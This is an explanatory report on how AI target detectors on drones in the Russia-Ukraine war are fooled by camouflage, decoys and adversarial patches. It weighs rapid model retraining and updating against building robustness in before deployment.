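# Rapid software updates as an answer to battlefield deception of AI

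## How is battlefield AI deceived, and what would updating it mean?

Many military drones now carry computer-vision software, which picks out vehicles, aircraft or buildings in images from an onboard camera. An enemy can mislead it by painting equipment, adding objects that break up a familiar outline, or setting out dummies. Designers can try to make the software hard to fool before troops receive it, or they can accept that some tricks will work and plan to send out corrected versions faster than the enemy comes up with new tricks. Most of the public evidence on this choice comes from Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, which began in February 2022 and in which both armies fly such drones.

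### What the AI on a strike drone does

The most numerous attack drone of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot steers it into a target by watching live video. The video and steering commands usually travel by radio, and a jammer can cut both with noise. Much of the AI on Ukrainian strike drones is there to fly the last stretch to the target when that happens. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards an old car moving along a dirt road and selected the car on a monitor. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the onboard computer flew the drone to the car. On this model the computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Breaking Defense (2025)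 gave a range of 100 to 1,000 metres for such systems in general.

Staying locked onto a target is simpler than recognising one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that lock-on software memorises an image of the target and follows it as it moves. The software tracks whatever the pilot pointed at and doesn't need a general description of what a truck looks like. It can fail even when no deception is visible. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment.

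Finding a target requires a detector, a model that finds and marks objects of given classes, such as trucks, in an image. The detector may run on the drone, or on a server that receives video from many drones, as the Avengers model does in Ukraine's video-analysis system Vezha. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine sends against vehicles far behind the front, reportedly has what RFE/RL calls a "choose-and-forget" attack sequence. The software may flag objects, the operator selects one, and the drone dives on it. This could let one operator oversee several drones at once.

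Drones can also use images to navigate. Where jamming or false satellite signals make GPS useless, a drone can compare the ground below it with stored pictures of the terrain. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons.

### What remains with the operator

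Few weapons combine all these functions. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI systems typically do not find, select and attack a target all on their own. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" to mean that software tracks, steers or navigates while a person makes the decisions in between.

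It is less clear how firmly the person stays in charge. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian initiative behind many of the country's new weapons, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Yet *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a reference work that describes the Hornet as detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. Both can be true if the reference work describes what the machine can do and Brave1 describes the rule its users follow, but outsiders have no good way to check that they follow it.

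Russia may already be carrying out some strikes without an operator. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a May 2025 report of a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six, chose targets and needed no approval for the final attack. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator. The systems run on single-board computers, one of which costs about $100.

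Different things fool people and detectors. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through a paint job that defeats a classifier. Paint should work best against a drone that searches for targets by itself, or against software that selects which objects an operator sees. It should be much less effective once a pilot has spotted a painted truck and pointed the drone at it.

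### How many such drones are in use

Ukraine put nearly 2 million drones on contract in 2024, but only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to the study that Breaking Defense summarised. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer had just called the technology "raw" and said its homing struggled to follow moving targets.

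That judgement is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on the fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys. In July 2026, the Ukrainian maker Skyfall and the Swiss-US company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with Skynode S, a computer and software package that flies the drone into a target the operator has designated (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). Ukraine also used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in the three months to early September, most of them with AI guidance, and dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis drone.

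These numbers are large compared with 2024 but small compared with the total. The mid-November *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) puts Ukraine's planned purchases for 2026 at 9 million drones, so 50,000 Shrikes would be little more than half of one per cent. The true share of AI-guided drones must be higher, since many other firms work on similar guidance, but it is probably still a minority. Ukraine's National Guard, for example, has mostly turned to fibre-optic drones instead. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of the drones it uses now trail a cable, up from about a fifth. A cable leaves no radio link to jam, which removes much of the reason for putting AI on a short-range drone.

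### How a detector learns

Engineers train a detection model on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it. A training program runs the model on each image, compares its boxes and labels with the human ones, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model responds to whatever visual features went together with the label "truck" in those images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that these features include colours, patterns, textures and gradients. For Russian army vehicles, forest-green paint and the letter Z would be obvious ones.

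The detector gives each candidate object a score, and the software reports only those above some threshold. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press such scores on pictures of Russian combat vehicles. Some vehicles in the foreground reached 90 per cent, while those farther away scored lower. Distance lowers the score because a target only a few pixels wide carries little information. Ordinary misses are also common. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the outlet that a model trained on plentiful footage of Russian tanks still missed many things that people could see.

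Deception exploits a more specific weakness, which is that training fits the model only to the kinds of image in the training set. An input unlike those images is out of distribution, and the model's output for it is unreliable. The model may give a real truck a low score or give a high score to something that isn't a truck. It still returns a score as usual and may give no sign that anything is wrong. If a real truck scores below the threshold, the operator sees no truck.

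### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image of 28 August 2023 showed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base, some 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres spread over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Other aircraft were soon covered in the same way. Some observers thought the tyres were makeshift armour against drones, while The War Zone, an American defence news site, argued that they were there to confuse the seekers on incoming missiles. The timing fits The War Zone's explanation, because Ukraine was then introducing a land-attack version of its Neptune missile with an infrared seeker. *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* explains that such a seeker compares what it detects with an image loaded before launch, and that missiles generally abort the attack if they find no match. Tyres break up the aircraft's infrared outline.

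A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models can find a plane from above but have difficulty once tyres cover its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024).

Tyres on an aircraft can confuse both a seeker that matches images and a trained detector, but the fixes differ. The seeker has a stored picture of its target, so the fix may be a new picture of the aircraft with tyres on it. The detector has parameters learned from thousands of pictures, so the fix is retraining on new labelled examples.

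The tyre-covered Su-34 is weaker evidence of a successful deception than its fame suggests. The Russian Telegram channel that showed the aircraft did not explain what the tyres were for, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, so their purpose is inferred, though the inference is a good one. In the remarks The War Zone quotes, Moore described a difficulty for models in general and cited no missile that had missed an aircraft because of tyres.

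### Jamming, camouflage, decoys and adversarial patches

Jamming, which is widespread in this war, cuts off a signal, while deception makes a sensor or model produce false output. The two need different remedies, since retraining a model cannot restore a lost radio link. But radio jamming does not affect a seeker or detector that works from a camera, so as AI guidance spreads, the defender has more reason to manipulate what the camera picks up.

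Camouflage hides a real target by making it look like something else, or like nothing in particular. The tyres are an example, as are the vivid stripes that Russian crews have painted on trucks to mislead Ukrainian drones. A decoy causes the opposite error by making a target appear where there is none. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a silhouette of a submarine, with a fake sail, at a naval base. The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used physical decoys more than Russia had. Good decoys are hard to counter by retraining, because a model can learn to reject a dummy only if the dummy looks different from the real thing in the available images. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough, and that a decoy has to reproduce the real aircraft's signature and the routine of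 activity around it.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a detector miss or misread the object that carries it. Its maker has a copy of the detector, or of a similar one, and uses a program to alter the pattern step by step, keeping the changes that move the detector's score in the desired direction. Someone painting with a roller is guessing at what will confuse the software. Most of what is publicly known about patches comes from experiments. RFE/RL's account of the striped trucks and The War Zone's account of the airfields mention no computed patterns, but this is weak evidence that neither army uses them, because a photograph of a garish truck cannot show how its owner chose the design.

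### Two answers to deception

A countermeasure is anything one side does to make the other side's system fail, such as using paint, decoys or jamming. Robustness at fielding is how well a system withstands countermeasures, including ones nobody has seen yet, when it is first issued. Designers can raise it by collecting more varied training images, adding a second kind of sensor such as a thermal camera, or training the model on deliberately misleading examples so that it learns to resist them, which is called adversarial training.

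All of this has drawbacks. A larger model needs more computing power, which adds weight to a single-use drone and drains its battery. A detector that tolerates more variation may also accept objects it should reject. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to extend that category to school buses. Detectors are partly narrow by design, even though this means a coat of paint can fool them.

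Retraining means changing a model's parameters by training it further, or from scratch, on new examples. As a strategy against deception, it starts only after the enemy has succeeded at least once. Someone has to notice that the detector is missing things, gather and label images of the new disguise, retrain the model and get it onto the drones, perhaps as an over-the-air update, which is sent over a network so that nobody has to return the device to its maker. The update delay is the time between a countermeasure taking effect and a corrected model being in use at the front. Moore complained about this delay. If relabelling and retraining take six months, and the enemy lays something else on the wings the next day, the work achieves very little. Moore wanted the people who use the models to be able to label new images themselves and send them off for retraining.

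An army can both train a model to resist deception before deployment and update it afterward, and a model that resists most tricks when first deployed needs fewer corrections later. The dispute is over how to divide scarce engineers and time between the two approaches, and which can be trusted against an enemy who is watching the results.

### Model, software or hardware

Accounts of the war often credit one side or the other with rapid iteration. Euromaidan Press, for example, attributes Ukraine's technical edge to its quick cycle of iteration and innovation and to the data it has collected. Such phrases can refer to three kinds of change.

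Updating a model replaces the detector's parameters so that it classifies tyre-covered bombers as bombers. This requires new images, labels and computing time, and it is the only one of the three that directly repairs a detector's blind spot. Other software on the drone can change without altering the detector. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, gave an example in a Financial Times report summarised in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026). When one of the Russian drones now attacking Kyiv is jammed, the standard program keeps it searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a different algorithm makes it strike anywhere. A programmer can switch between these behaviours by rewriting instructions, without any new images.

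Hardware changes, which involve factories and supply lines, account for some of the most conspicuous adaptation of the war. The clearest example is the fibre-optic cable, which Russia scaled up while Ukrainian firms were still working on AI for the last stretch of flight. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that the cable had turned out far more effective. It was a fast and successful answer to jamming, but it isn't evidence of how quickly anyone can retrain a detector. Skynode S involves both hardware and software. Fitting the computer to 50,000 Shrikes takes months, but once it is on board, later changes to the guidance could in principle be delivered as a file.

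## Why might fast updating beat robustness built in beforehand?

The popular case for speed is that a system that takes ten years to develop may be useless before troops receive it. Russia has responded to each new Ukrainian drone with a countermeasure, and Ukraine has responded to each countermeasure with a modified drone. Brull (2026), in *The drone war is becoming a race to adapt, rather than perfect*, concludes that Europe should copy the Ukrainians and aim for "good enough for now". Brull runs a German company that makes radar-absorbing fibres for drones and so has a commercial interest in the race, but the history is broadly right. It is a good argument against ten-year development programmes but a weaker one against robustness, because engineers can make a detector harder to fool in far less than ten years.

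### Adaptability, robustness and resilience

Military writers distinguish several ways of coping with surprise. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, West, Keene and colleagues define robustness as the ability to function despite disturbances or unexpected stresses, and give the example of an armoured vehicle that withstands repeated impacts. Resilience is the ability to recover after damage or failure, and flexibility is the ability to perform several roles planned in advance. Adaptability means creating or modifying an approach because the environment or the enemy has changed.

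A Ukrainian detector that looks for Russian trucks is robust if it still finds a truck after the crew has painted stripes on it. A flexible drone might carry one model for daylight and another for thermal images, and let the pilot choose. A resilient unit can lose most of its drones one day and fly again the next, but if the new drones carry the old detector, the same stripes will fool it again. An adaptable unit gets a new detector trained to recognize striped trucks.

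West and colleagues want soldiers to make such changes between engagements because they consider adapting mid-fight unrealistic with current technology. They propose that an army should be able to produce, validate and deploy an update within 24 to 72 hours. In one of their examples, technicians update a drone's image-recognition model overnight so that it recognises a new enemy uniform by morning. Australia is not close to meeting this target. West and colleagues report that its forces have no dedicated teams, uniformed specialists or standing approval process for such updates.

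The paper treats robustness as a complement to adaptability, because a robust system survives long enough for someone to improve it. But it also claims that frequent improvement between contacts guarantees "tactical overmatch", which is a strong claim to base on three short case studies.

### The argument in five premises

For fast updating to be a good answer to deception, at least five things have to be true:

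1. Designers cannot foresee every countermeasure, so some will work against any detector they issue.
2. Troops or engineers will notice when a countermeasure is working.
3. They can gather useful images and retrain the model before the enemy changes its methods again.
4. The corrected model will reach the drones that need it.
5. The corrected model will not break more than it mends.

A countermeasure works only if the army notices the deception, retrains the model, delivers the update and ensures that it is safe. As an invented example, if each step independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. An army with excellent retraining can therefore still get little from it if the other steps are unreliable.

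The argument also lacks a comparison with robustness. Its five premises show that updating works, but not that a month of engineering spent on faster updates prevents more failures than the same month spent on a sturdier model. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* leans towards speed. It holds that constraints which push engineers towards quick deployment and low cost can produce better battlefield adaptation, and cites a Russian reconnaissance drone that now detects and tracks targets automatically. That example shows Russia fielding machine vision under constraint, but not how easily paint would fool it.

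Developers cannot foresee everything an enemy will do. In a training exercise that West and colleagues describe, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. None of this was in the system's training data, so it did not recognise them as human. Hoagland (2026), in *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action*, argues that the jamming frequencies American forces meet in a future war will be ones the enemy developed the week before, whatever a procurement requirements document said years earlier.

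Still, a detector can withstand a trick its designers didn't foresee. A thermal camera can pick up a warm engine under vivid stripes even if no designer imagined the stripes. The case for fast updating depends on how many unforeseen tricks still work against a well-prepared detector. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which attackers design new patterns against models that have already had adversarial training.

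A detector's failure is harder to notice than a radio's or a guided shell's. When a jammer cuts the link, the pilot loses the picture. When guided shells stop hitting their targets, gunners can count the misses. Lord and Patt's *Compiling Advantage* reports that the efficiency of Excalibur, an American precision artillery round, fell from 70 per cent when Ukraine first used it to 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. When a detector misses a striped truck, there is no such sign of failure, so someone has to look at the footage and spot the truck.

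Often there may be no footage. A strike drone that has lost its radio link can fly into the wrong object without anyone learning why. This premise therefore depends on how armies record and review drone footage, and on whether other drones are watching.

Lord and Patt give two rough figures from Ukraine for how long equipment stays effective. A radio lasts about three months before Russian jamming catches up with it, and a new weapon peaks about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. A retraining team would also need to know how long the enemy keeps using a particular disguise, which could be quite different. A crew can repaint one truck in an afternoon, but an army needs much longer to repaint thousands.

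In the most relevant case, recounted by West and colleagues, Russian forces introduced camouflage and decoys in mid-2022 that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian soldiers sent fresh images of the camouflage to volunteer programmers, who retrained the model. Within days, a software patch restored the ability of drones in the field to detect Russian positions.

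If the account is accurate, it supports the argument for fast updating. But West and colleagues name no unit or model and give no detection rates from before or after the patch. Mid-2022 is also early for such a system, because AI targeting came into large-scale use only in 2025. The case deserves modest weight unless the wider record of the war supports it.

In Hoagland's first-hand account, Ukrainian engineers often answered Russian jamming within days and sometimes within hours, and in many cases the drone was flying again in a day or two. But they did this by changing frequencies, replacing antennas or adopting new navigation methods, none of which requires labeling images.

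Whether a corrected model reaches the drones depends partly on who is allowed to change the software. Lord and Patt report that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50 per cent efficiency with their drones, while units that must send feedback to the original manufacturer struggle to reach 20 per cent. It isn't clear what counts as efficiency here. Units with programmers are probably better staffed in other ways too, so faster software changes may explain only part of the gap. Measurements of update delays at the front, including time spent waiting for permission or a network connection, would settle this.

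An update may also do harm, a possibility that popular accounts cover least. A detector trained to recognise bombers under tyres may start to mistake heaps of tyres for bombers. West and colleagues raise a related worry about the Ukrainian volunteers. Changes that units arrange for themselves may go out without quality checks, and units that each rely on their own local programmers may end up with drones that behave differently. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* similarly warns that without rigorous and independent testing, the Pentagon may field systems that look formidable on paper but falter in combat. The obvious way to gauge this risk is to study past cases in which a hurried update broke working software.

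### The precedent in electronic warfare

Air forces have run a version of this cycle for decades. A combat aircraft carries a receiver that compares enemy radar signals with a library of known ones, so that the crew learns what is tracking them and the aircraft can respond with suitable jamming. If the enemy introduces a new radar, or changes how an old one transmits, the library has no matching entry, and specialists must write one and distribute it in a mission data file.

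During the Cold War, reprogramming an electronic warfare system to counter a new signal could take weeks to months, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s* (2024). The signal had to go back to a laboratory, where engineers devised a fix that then had to be sent to the field. The US Air Force now has a permanent organisation for this work, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, created in 2021. The wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group* lists five squadrons in the group that fields this software and tests faster ways to reprogram it. Even these specialists have found it hard to work quickly. Aronson, in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, describes the wing's trial of a new process, Agile Integrated Reprogramming, meant to better suit wartime timelines.

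The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's work on Ukraine's F-16s in 2024 gives a more precise figure. The 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron had to reprogram an unfamiliar electronic warfare system. In the wing's *Dominate the spectrum*, the squadron's director says the team figured out the system in two weeks, then went abroad to develop the mission data file with a partner nation. The two weeks don't include developing that file. The director also called the achievement unheard of, so it is a poor guide to what the squadron can do routinely.

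Australia has a comparable body, the Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit, which regularly produces new mission data files for deployed aircraft. West and colleagues want to copy it for robots and AI. The precedent shows that armed forces can keep staff dedicated to updating threat-recognition software and can get the updates onto aircraft in service.

Detectors differ from radar libraries in two ways. A receiver can record a signal it fails to identify, which exposes the gap in the library, whereas a detector that misses a disguised truck may record nothing unusual. Engineers can also add a new radar to a library without changing most other entries, then focus their checks on the new entry and similar ones. A detector uses the same parameters for every class of object, so retraining it on striped trucks can change how it scores tanks or buses. Decades of electronic warfare are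 therefore good evidence about delivering updates, but much weaker evidence that an army will notice its detector's failures or avoid creating new ones.

### The Hudson Institute's case for adaptation

Clark, Crone and Patt, in *The Quick and the Dead*, make the fullest recent case for speed. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published the study in March 2026. Its central claim is that when two forces meet again and again, the one that changes faster can win decisively, even if the other has better weapons and more firepower. The authors call their concept "Adaptation in Contact" and describe it as a loop with three steps:

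1. Fighting and technical intelligence generate data.
2. Developers use the data to produce updated tactics, software and system configurations.
3. The force receives validated changes before the adversary can react.

The changes happen between engagements, as in the Australian proposal. A brilliant decision in battle helps the unit that made it, but an enemy countermeasure can undo that benefit at once. Clark and colleagues think an institution that keeps producing new changes has a more durable advantage.

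They think this matters more than it used to because cloud computing, AI and cheap sensors are available to everyone. They compare the situation to nineteenth-century railways. All the major powers had tracks and telegraph lines, but Prussia built the organisation to use them in war and could concentrate its armies faster than its opponents could react. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an interview about the study on the podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark said Ukraine had shown there is "no final answer", because the opponent is adapting too.

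The study's main example is Ukraine's drone boats in the Black Sea. Teams of operators and technologists kept revising the boats' hulls, payloads and autonomy, using data from each engagement. A small force thereby kept Russia's fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports. Repeated revision surely helped, but the revisions mixed hardware with software, and Ukraine also attacked the fleet with missiles. We therefore can't tell from this example how much of the success came from speed, and we can learn even less from it about retraining a detector.

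Clark and colleagues also write that they demonstrate their central claim analytically. Their executive summary doesn't set out the assumptions, and Clark didn't discuss them in the interview, which dealt mostly with Ukraine, Iran, China and the Houthis. The claim itself requires repeated engagements, so the weaker force has to survive the early ones, and it requires one side to stay faster than the other. An analysis of this kind can show that speed can outweigh firepower under some conditions. Whether those conditions resemble a detector facing painted trucks depends partly on how the update delay compares with how long each disguise lasts.

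*Beyond the Battlefield* reports a similar result from a separate simulation, in which attackers look for weak points in infrastructure and defenders decide what to repair first. How fast each side adjusted its tactics mattered more than its starting strength, though this result too concerns the long run. The researchers call their model an abstraction.

The argument depends on one side staying faster, and that condition looks fragile. Clark told From the Crow's Nest that the Ukrainians had adapted faster than the Russians, but that the Russians have since begun to keep up, which is part of the reason for the stalemate. Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, agrees that Russia is changing its tactics, training and force structure in response to the same battlefield. Buzzard led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than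 30 trips there over two years. Ryan (2026) writes in *Fast Following* that military lessons now travel in weeks. Clark and colleagues could reply that an enemy can copy a trick more easily than it can copy the institution that produces tricks. That seems right, but Russia appears to have built at least some of that institution.

As for the United States, Clark and colleagues identify three institutional barriers to faster adaptation:

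- The people who fight are separate from the people who equip them.
- A wall divides military operations from intelligence authorities.
- Acquisition and budgeting depend on predictions of what the force will need, when they should respond to what it needs now.

Classification reviews add weeks, moving funds adds months, and milestone approvals add years. Clark said in the interview that planners build a budget about three years before it takes effect. An American unit whose detector had stopped detecting trucks could face all of these delays, because its footage might be classified, its contractor might have no money for new labels, and the office that bought the drone might be working to an older specification. Hoagland notes that even an urgent request can take up to a year to produce a first solution and two years to reach the whole force.

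In the third step of their loop, Clark and colleagues specify that the Pentagon should send out only validated changes. They want simulation environments that "stress-test adaptations under controlled adversity" and secure channels that can deliver validated updates to the front in hours. In the interview, Clark said that developing ideas faster is of little use if each one then waits for a slot at a test range, and called for much more virtual testing, with instruments on deployed units as part of the test programme.

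Shawn Venditti, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, came to a similar view through a US military research programme on adaptive radar countermeasures. At the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Venditti recalled that the programme focused on algorithms for roughly two years, until the team realised the central problem was how to evaluate them. The serious case for speed therefore already includes a good deal of preparation before the fighting starts, because an army can't build a realistic simulation of disguised vehicles in the 72 hours after a new disguise appears.

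### The case for robustness first

An update comes after a failure, and the first failure may decide the outcome. An enemy with a disguise that defeats a detector can save it for the opening night of an offensive, use it on every vehicle at once, and reach its objective before anyone has labelled images for an update. The Hudson claim about repeated engagements has little bearing on a case decided by a single engagement. Excalibur's decline took six weeks, which gave Ukraine some warning, but a disguise kept secret until the offensive would give none.

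Some errors also can't be undone by a later update. If a detector misses a truck, the army loses a drone or an opportunity, but if it mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier and the weapon strikes without an operator's approval, a better model the following week can't undo the harm to the passengers. The more freedom a drone has to select and attack targets, the stronger the reason to find such mistakes beforehand.

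Robustness also reduces how many updates an army needs. Suppose an enemy tries 20 disguises in a year. If half of them work, the defender's engineers face ten rounds of collecting footage, labelling, retraining and testing. If a sturdier detector lets only two through, they face two rounds and can spend more time on each. They also have fewer chances to introduce a fault or train the detector on images the enemy has tampered with. Deception becomes harder for the enemy too. Paint may defeat a daylight camera, but a crew that has to beat a thermal camera as well must also hide the engine's heat.

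If a force learns quickly from what it sees, an enemy can mislead it by choosing what to show. Clark suggested in the interview that the United States should sometimes show China behaviour it would not use in combat, to mislead Chinese planners. China or Russia could do the same to an army that retrains its detectors on the latest footage, by displaying one kind of camouflage for months and saving another for the attack.

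Frequent changes can also conflict with mass production. Sam Lisbonne of Saronic, a maker of autonomous boats, told the Hudson Institute audience that Ukraine teaches one lesson about adaptation and another about mass, and that the two conflict. Factories build in quantity by making everything the same. As a compromise, Saronic keeps the basic boat constant and changes its payloads and software. This objection therefore applies more to frequent hardware changes than to new model files, although an army with five versions of a detector in service still has to track which drone carries which version.

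Supporters of fast updating rightly point out that nobody can confirm a detector is robust against disguises nobody has thought of, and that a force that trusts its preparations too much may have no second plan. Clark makes this criticism of China's long-range missile programme, which an opponent could frustrate by finding countermeasures. These are reasons to be able to update, but they do not justify skimping on robustness, because whether the first disguise works depends on the model already on the drone.

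How much a first failure matters depends heavily on the weapon. Small drones attack trucks every day and in large numbers, so an early miss does little harm and the next engagement may be only an hour away. The case for fast updating is strongest for weapons like these. A long-range raid on parked bombers may take months to prepare, and if tyres on the wings stop the model from recognising the bombers, the enemy can move them before a corrected model is ready.

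## What does it take to turn combat footage into an updated model?

Suppose Russian crews paint their trucks with a new pattern of stripes, and the detector on one type of Ukrainian strike drone stops finding them. To fix the detector, someone has to record the striped trucks, upload the footage to a server, pick out and label useful frames, retrain the model, check it, shrink it to fit the drone's computer and install it on drones already near the front. Retraining is probably one of the shorter steps. Collecting and labelling the right images is likely to take longer, and so is installing the new model on every drone.

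### Getting the footage back

A reconnaissance drone usually returns with its recordings. A strike drone's onboard recordings are destroyed when it explodes, leaving only the video it transmitted, if someone on the ground recorded it. That video tends to break up in the last seconds, when the camera is closest to the target, because the drone drops low and trees or jamming cut the link. Radio video can also be noisier than the images the onboard software processes, so a model trained on ground recordings learns from images somewhat different from those it will process in flight.

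Fibre-optic drones avoid both problems, because the cable carries a clean picture until impact. The National Guard's turn to cable may therefore also give AI developers close-range footage of Russian vehicles under their latest disguises. A second drone can also film a strike from a distance, but a truck that fills the strike drone's view may be only a few dozen pixels wide in the other drone's video.

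Ukraine has plenty of footage overall. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, told The Japan Times (2024) that it had collected 2 million hours since 2022. By March 2026 Ukraine had over 9,000 drones in the air, collecting many terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

Uploading one terabyte of footage over a 20-megabit connection takes more than four and a half days, so a frontline unit has good reason to send compressed video or short clips and leave the rest on memory cards. Developers told Euromaidan Press that the data is often spread across separate databases and units, which makes it hard to assemble. Units also have reason to be careful with the footage because it can reveal where they operate and how they pick targets, according to a developer known as "Walrus", who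 builds AI drones for the National Guard.

Russia seems to be worse placed than Ukraine. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told the outlet that Russian forces could not save much of their drone footage because they relied heavily on Western servers. She said they now need both a system like Ukraine's and a domestic cloud to run it on. China could supply the cloud, so Russia may not lack one for long.

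### DELTA and Avengers

Much of the Ukrainian footage goes into DELTA, the battle-management system that puts reports from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared digital map. Vezha, DELTA's live-video component, lets several analysts watch the same stream and log what they see. The Avengers models run on that video and mark equipment they recognise.

Frontline drones produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* put the number the system analyses at over 100,000 a month in August. The higher figure is probably more recent, since the lower one comes from an earlier ministry statement.

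In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry reported that Avengers could identify about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video streams and took 2.2 seconds to detect an object. That is fast enough for an analyst at a screen but would be too slow for a strike drone, which at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in that time. The figures therefore describe software on a server and are of little use for judging the detectors on drones.

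The 70 per cent is harder to interpret, because the ministry hasn't explained how it counted the equipment that Avengers missed. If it compared the model with human analysts watching the same video, a vehicle disguised well enough to fool the analysts wasn't counted. There is also no public figure for false alarms, and a detector can raise its detection rate by reporting more doubtful objects. The same figure, about 70 per cent, reappeared in August 2026. The ministry may have repeated an old number, or a year of new data may have only offset harder footage and new disguises. The two explanations have very different implications for the case for updating, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

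A detector can go out of date quickly even when nobody is trying to fool it, as the history of Avengers shows. CSIS recounts that volunteers began the project in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras along major roads, where Russian columns were passing. They labelled the footage and trained models to recognise the vehicles. Then the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, and the roads emptied. The volunteers had to switch to drone video, in which vehicles appear at many sizes, angles and resolutions. The road-camera footage and the models trained on it lost much of their value within months of the invasion.

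CSIS concluded from this and other cases that target-recognition models need a continuous supply of real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy refines its evasion. The finding is based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, not on measurements of how fast accuracy falls. It is still plausible, and it helps explain an inconsistency in the study. CSIS says in one place that AI can see through decoys and camouflage, but in another lists them among AI's most pressing problems. A detector may well be fooled only by tricks that are absent from its training data.

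### Finding the frames worth labelling

Most drone video shows fields, trees and ruins. Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, put Avengers' detections at more than 12,000 a week, or about 50,000 a month. With 50,000 to 100,000 streams a month, that is one detection for every one or two streams, and each stream may run for many minutes.

The most useful frames for an update are the ones the current model gets wrong. Software can easily find a few kinds of these, such as frames where an object scored just below the detection threshold or where the model lost a truck it had marked in the previous frame. A very good disguise leaves neither sign, so someone has to compare the model's output with an independent record of what was there.

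Vezha could supply such a record. Analysts still do most of the classifying and logging by hand, according to CSIS, so a program could list every vehicle that a person logged and the model missed. If the list suddenly filled with striped trucks, the engineers would know about the stripes within days. Whether the Avengers team runs such a comparison is not public.

Two features of the system make it harder to discover disguises that fool the model. First, Vezha uses AI to rank live streams by how much activity they show, and gives low priority to flights over relatively empty fields. If a disguise defeats the model, the ranking software may treat a field full of disguised trucks as empty, and fewer people will watch the stream that would expose the problem. Second, the strike recordings leave out targets that nobody found. Ukrainian drones recorded around 820,000 verified strikes in 2025,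 according to Macaulay. These recordings make an excellent library of targets that somebody did find, but they don't include trucks that every pilot overlooked.

### Labelling

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has an archive of 5 million labelled frames, according to its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 30 frames a second, that equals about 46 hours of continuous video, whereas OCHI alone had gathered 2 million hours by the end of 2024. The comparison shows how little of the raw footage anyone has labelled. It somewhat understates the archive's value, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and 5 million well-chosen frames teach a model far more than 46 hours of one flight would.

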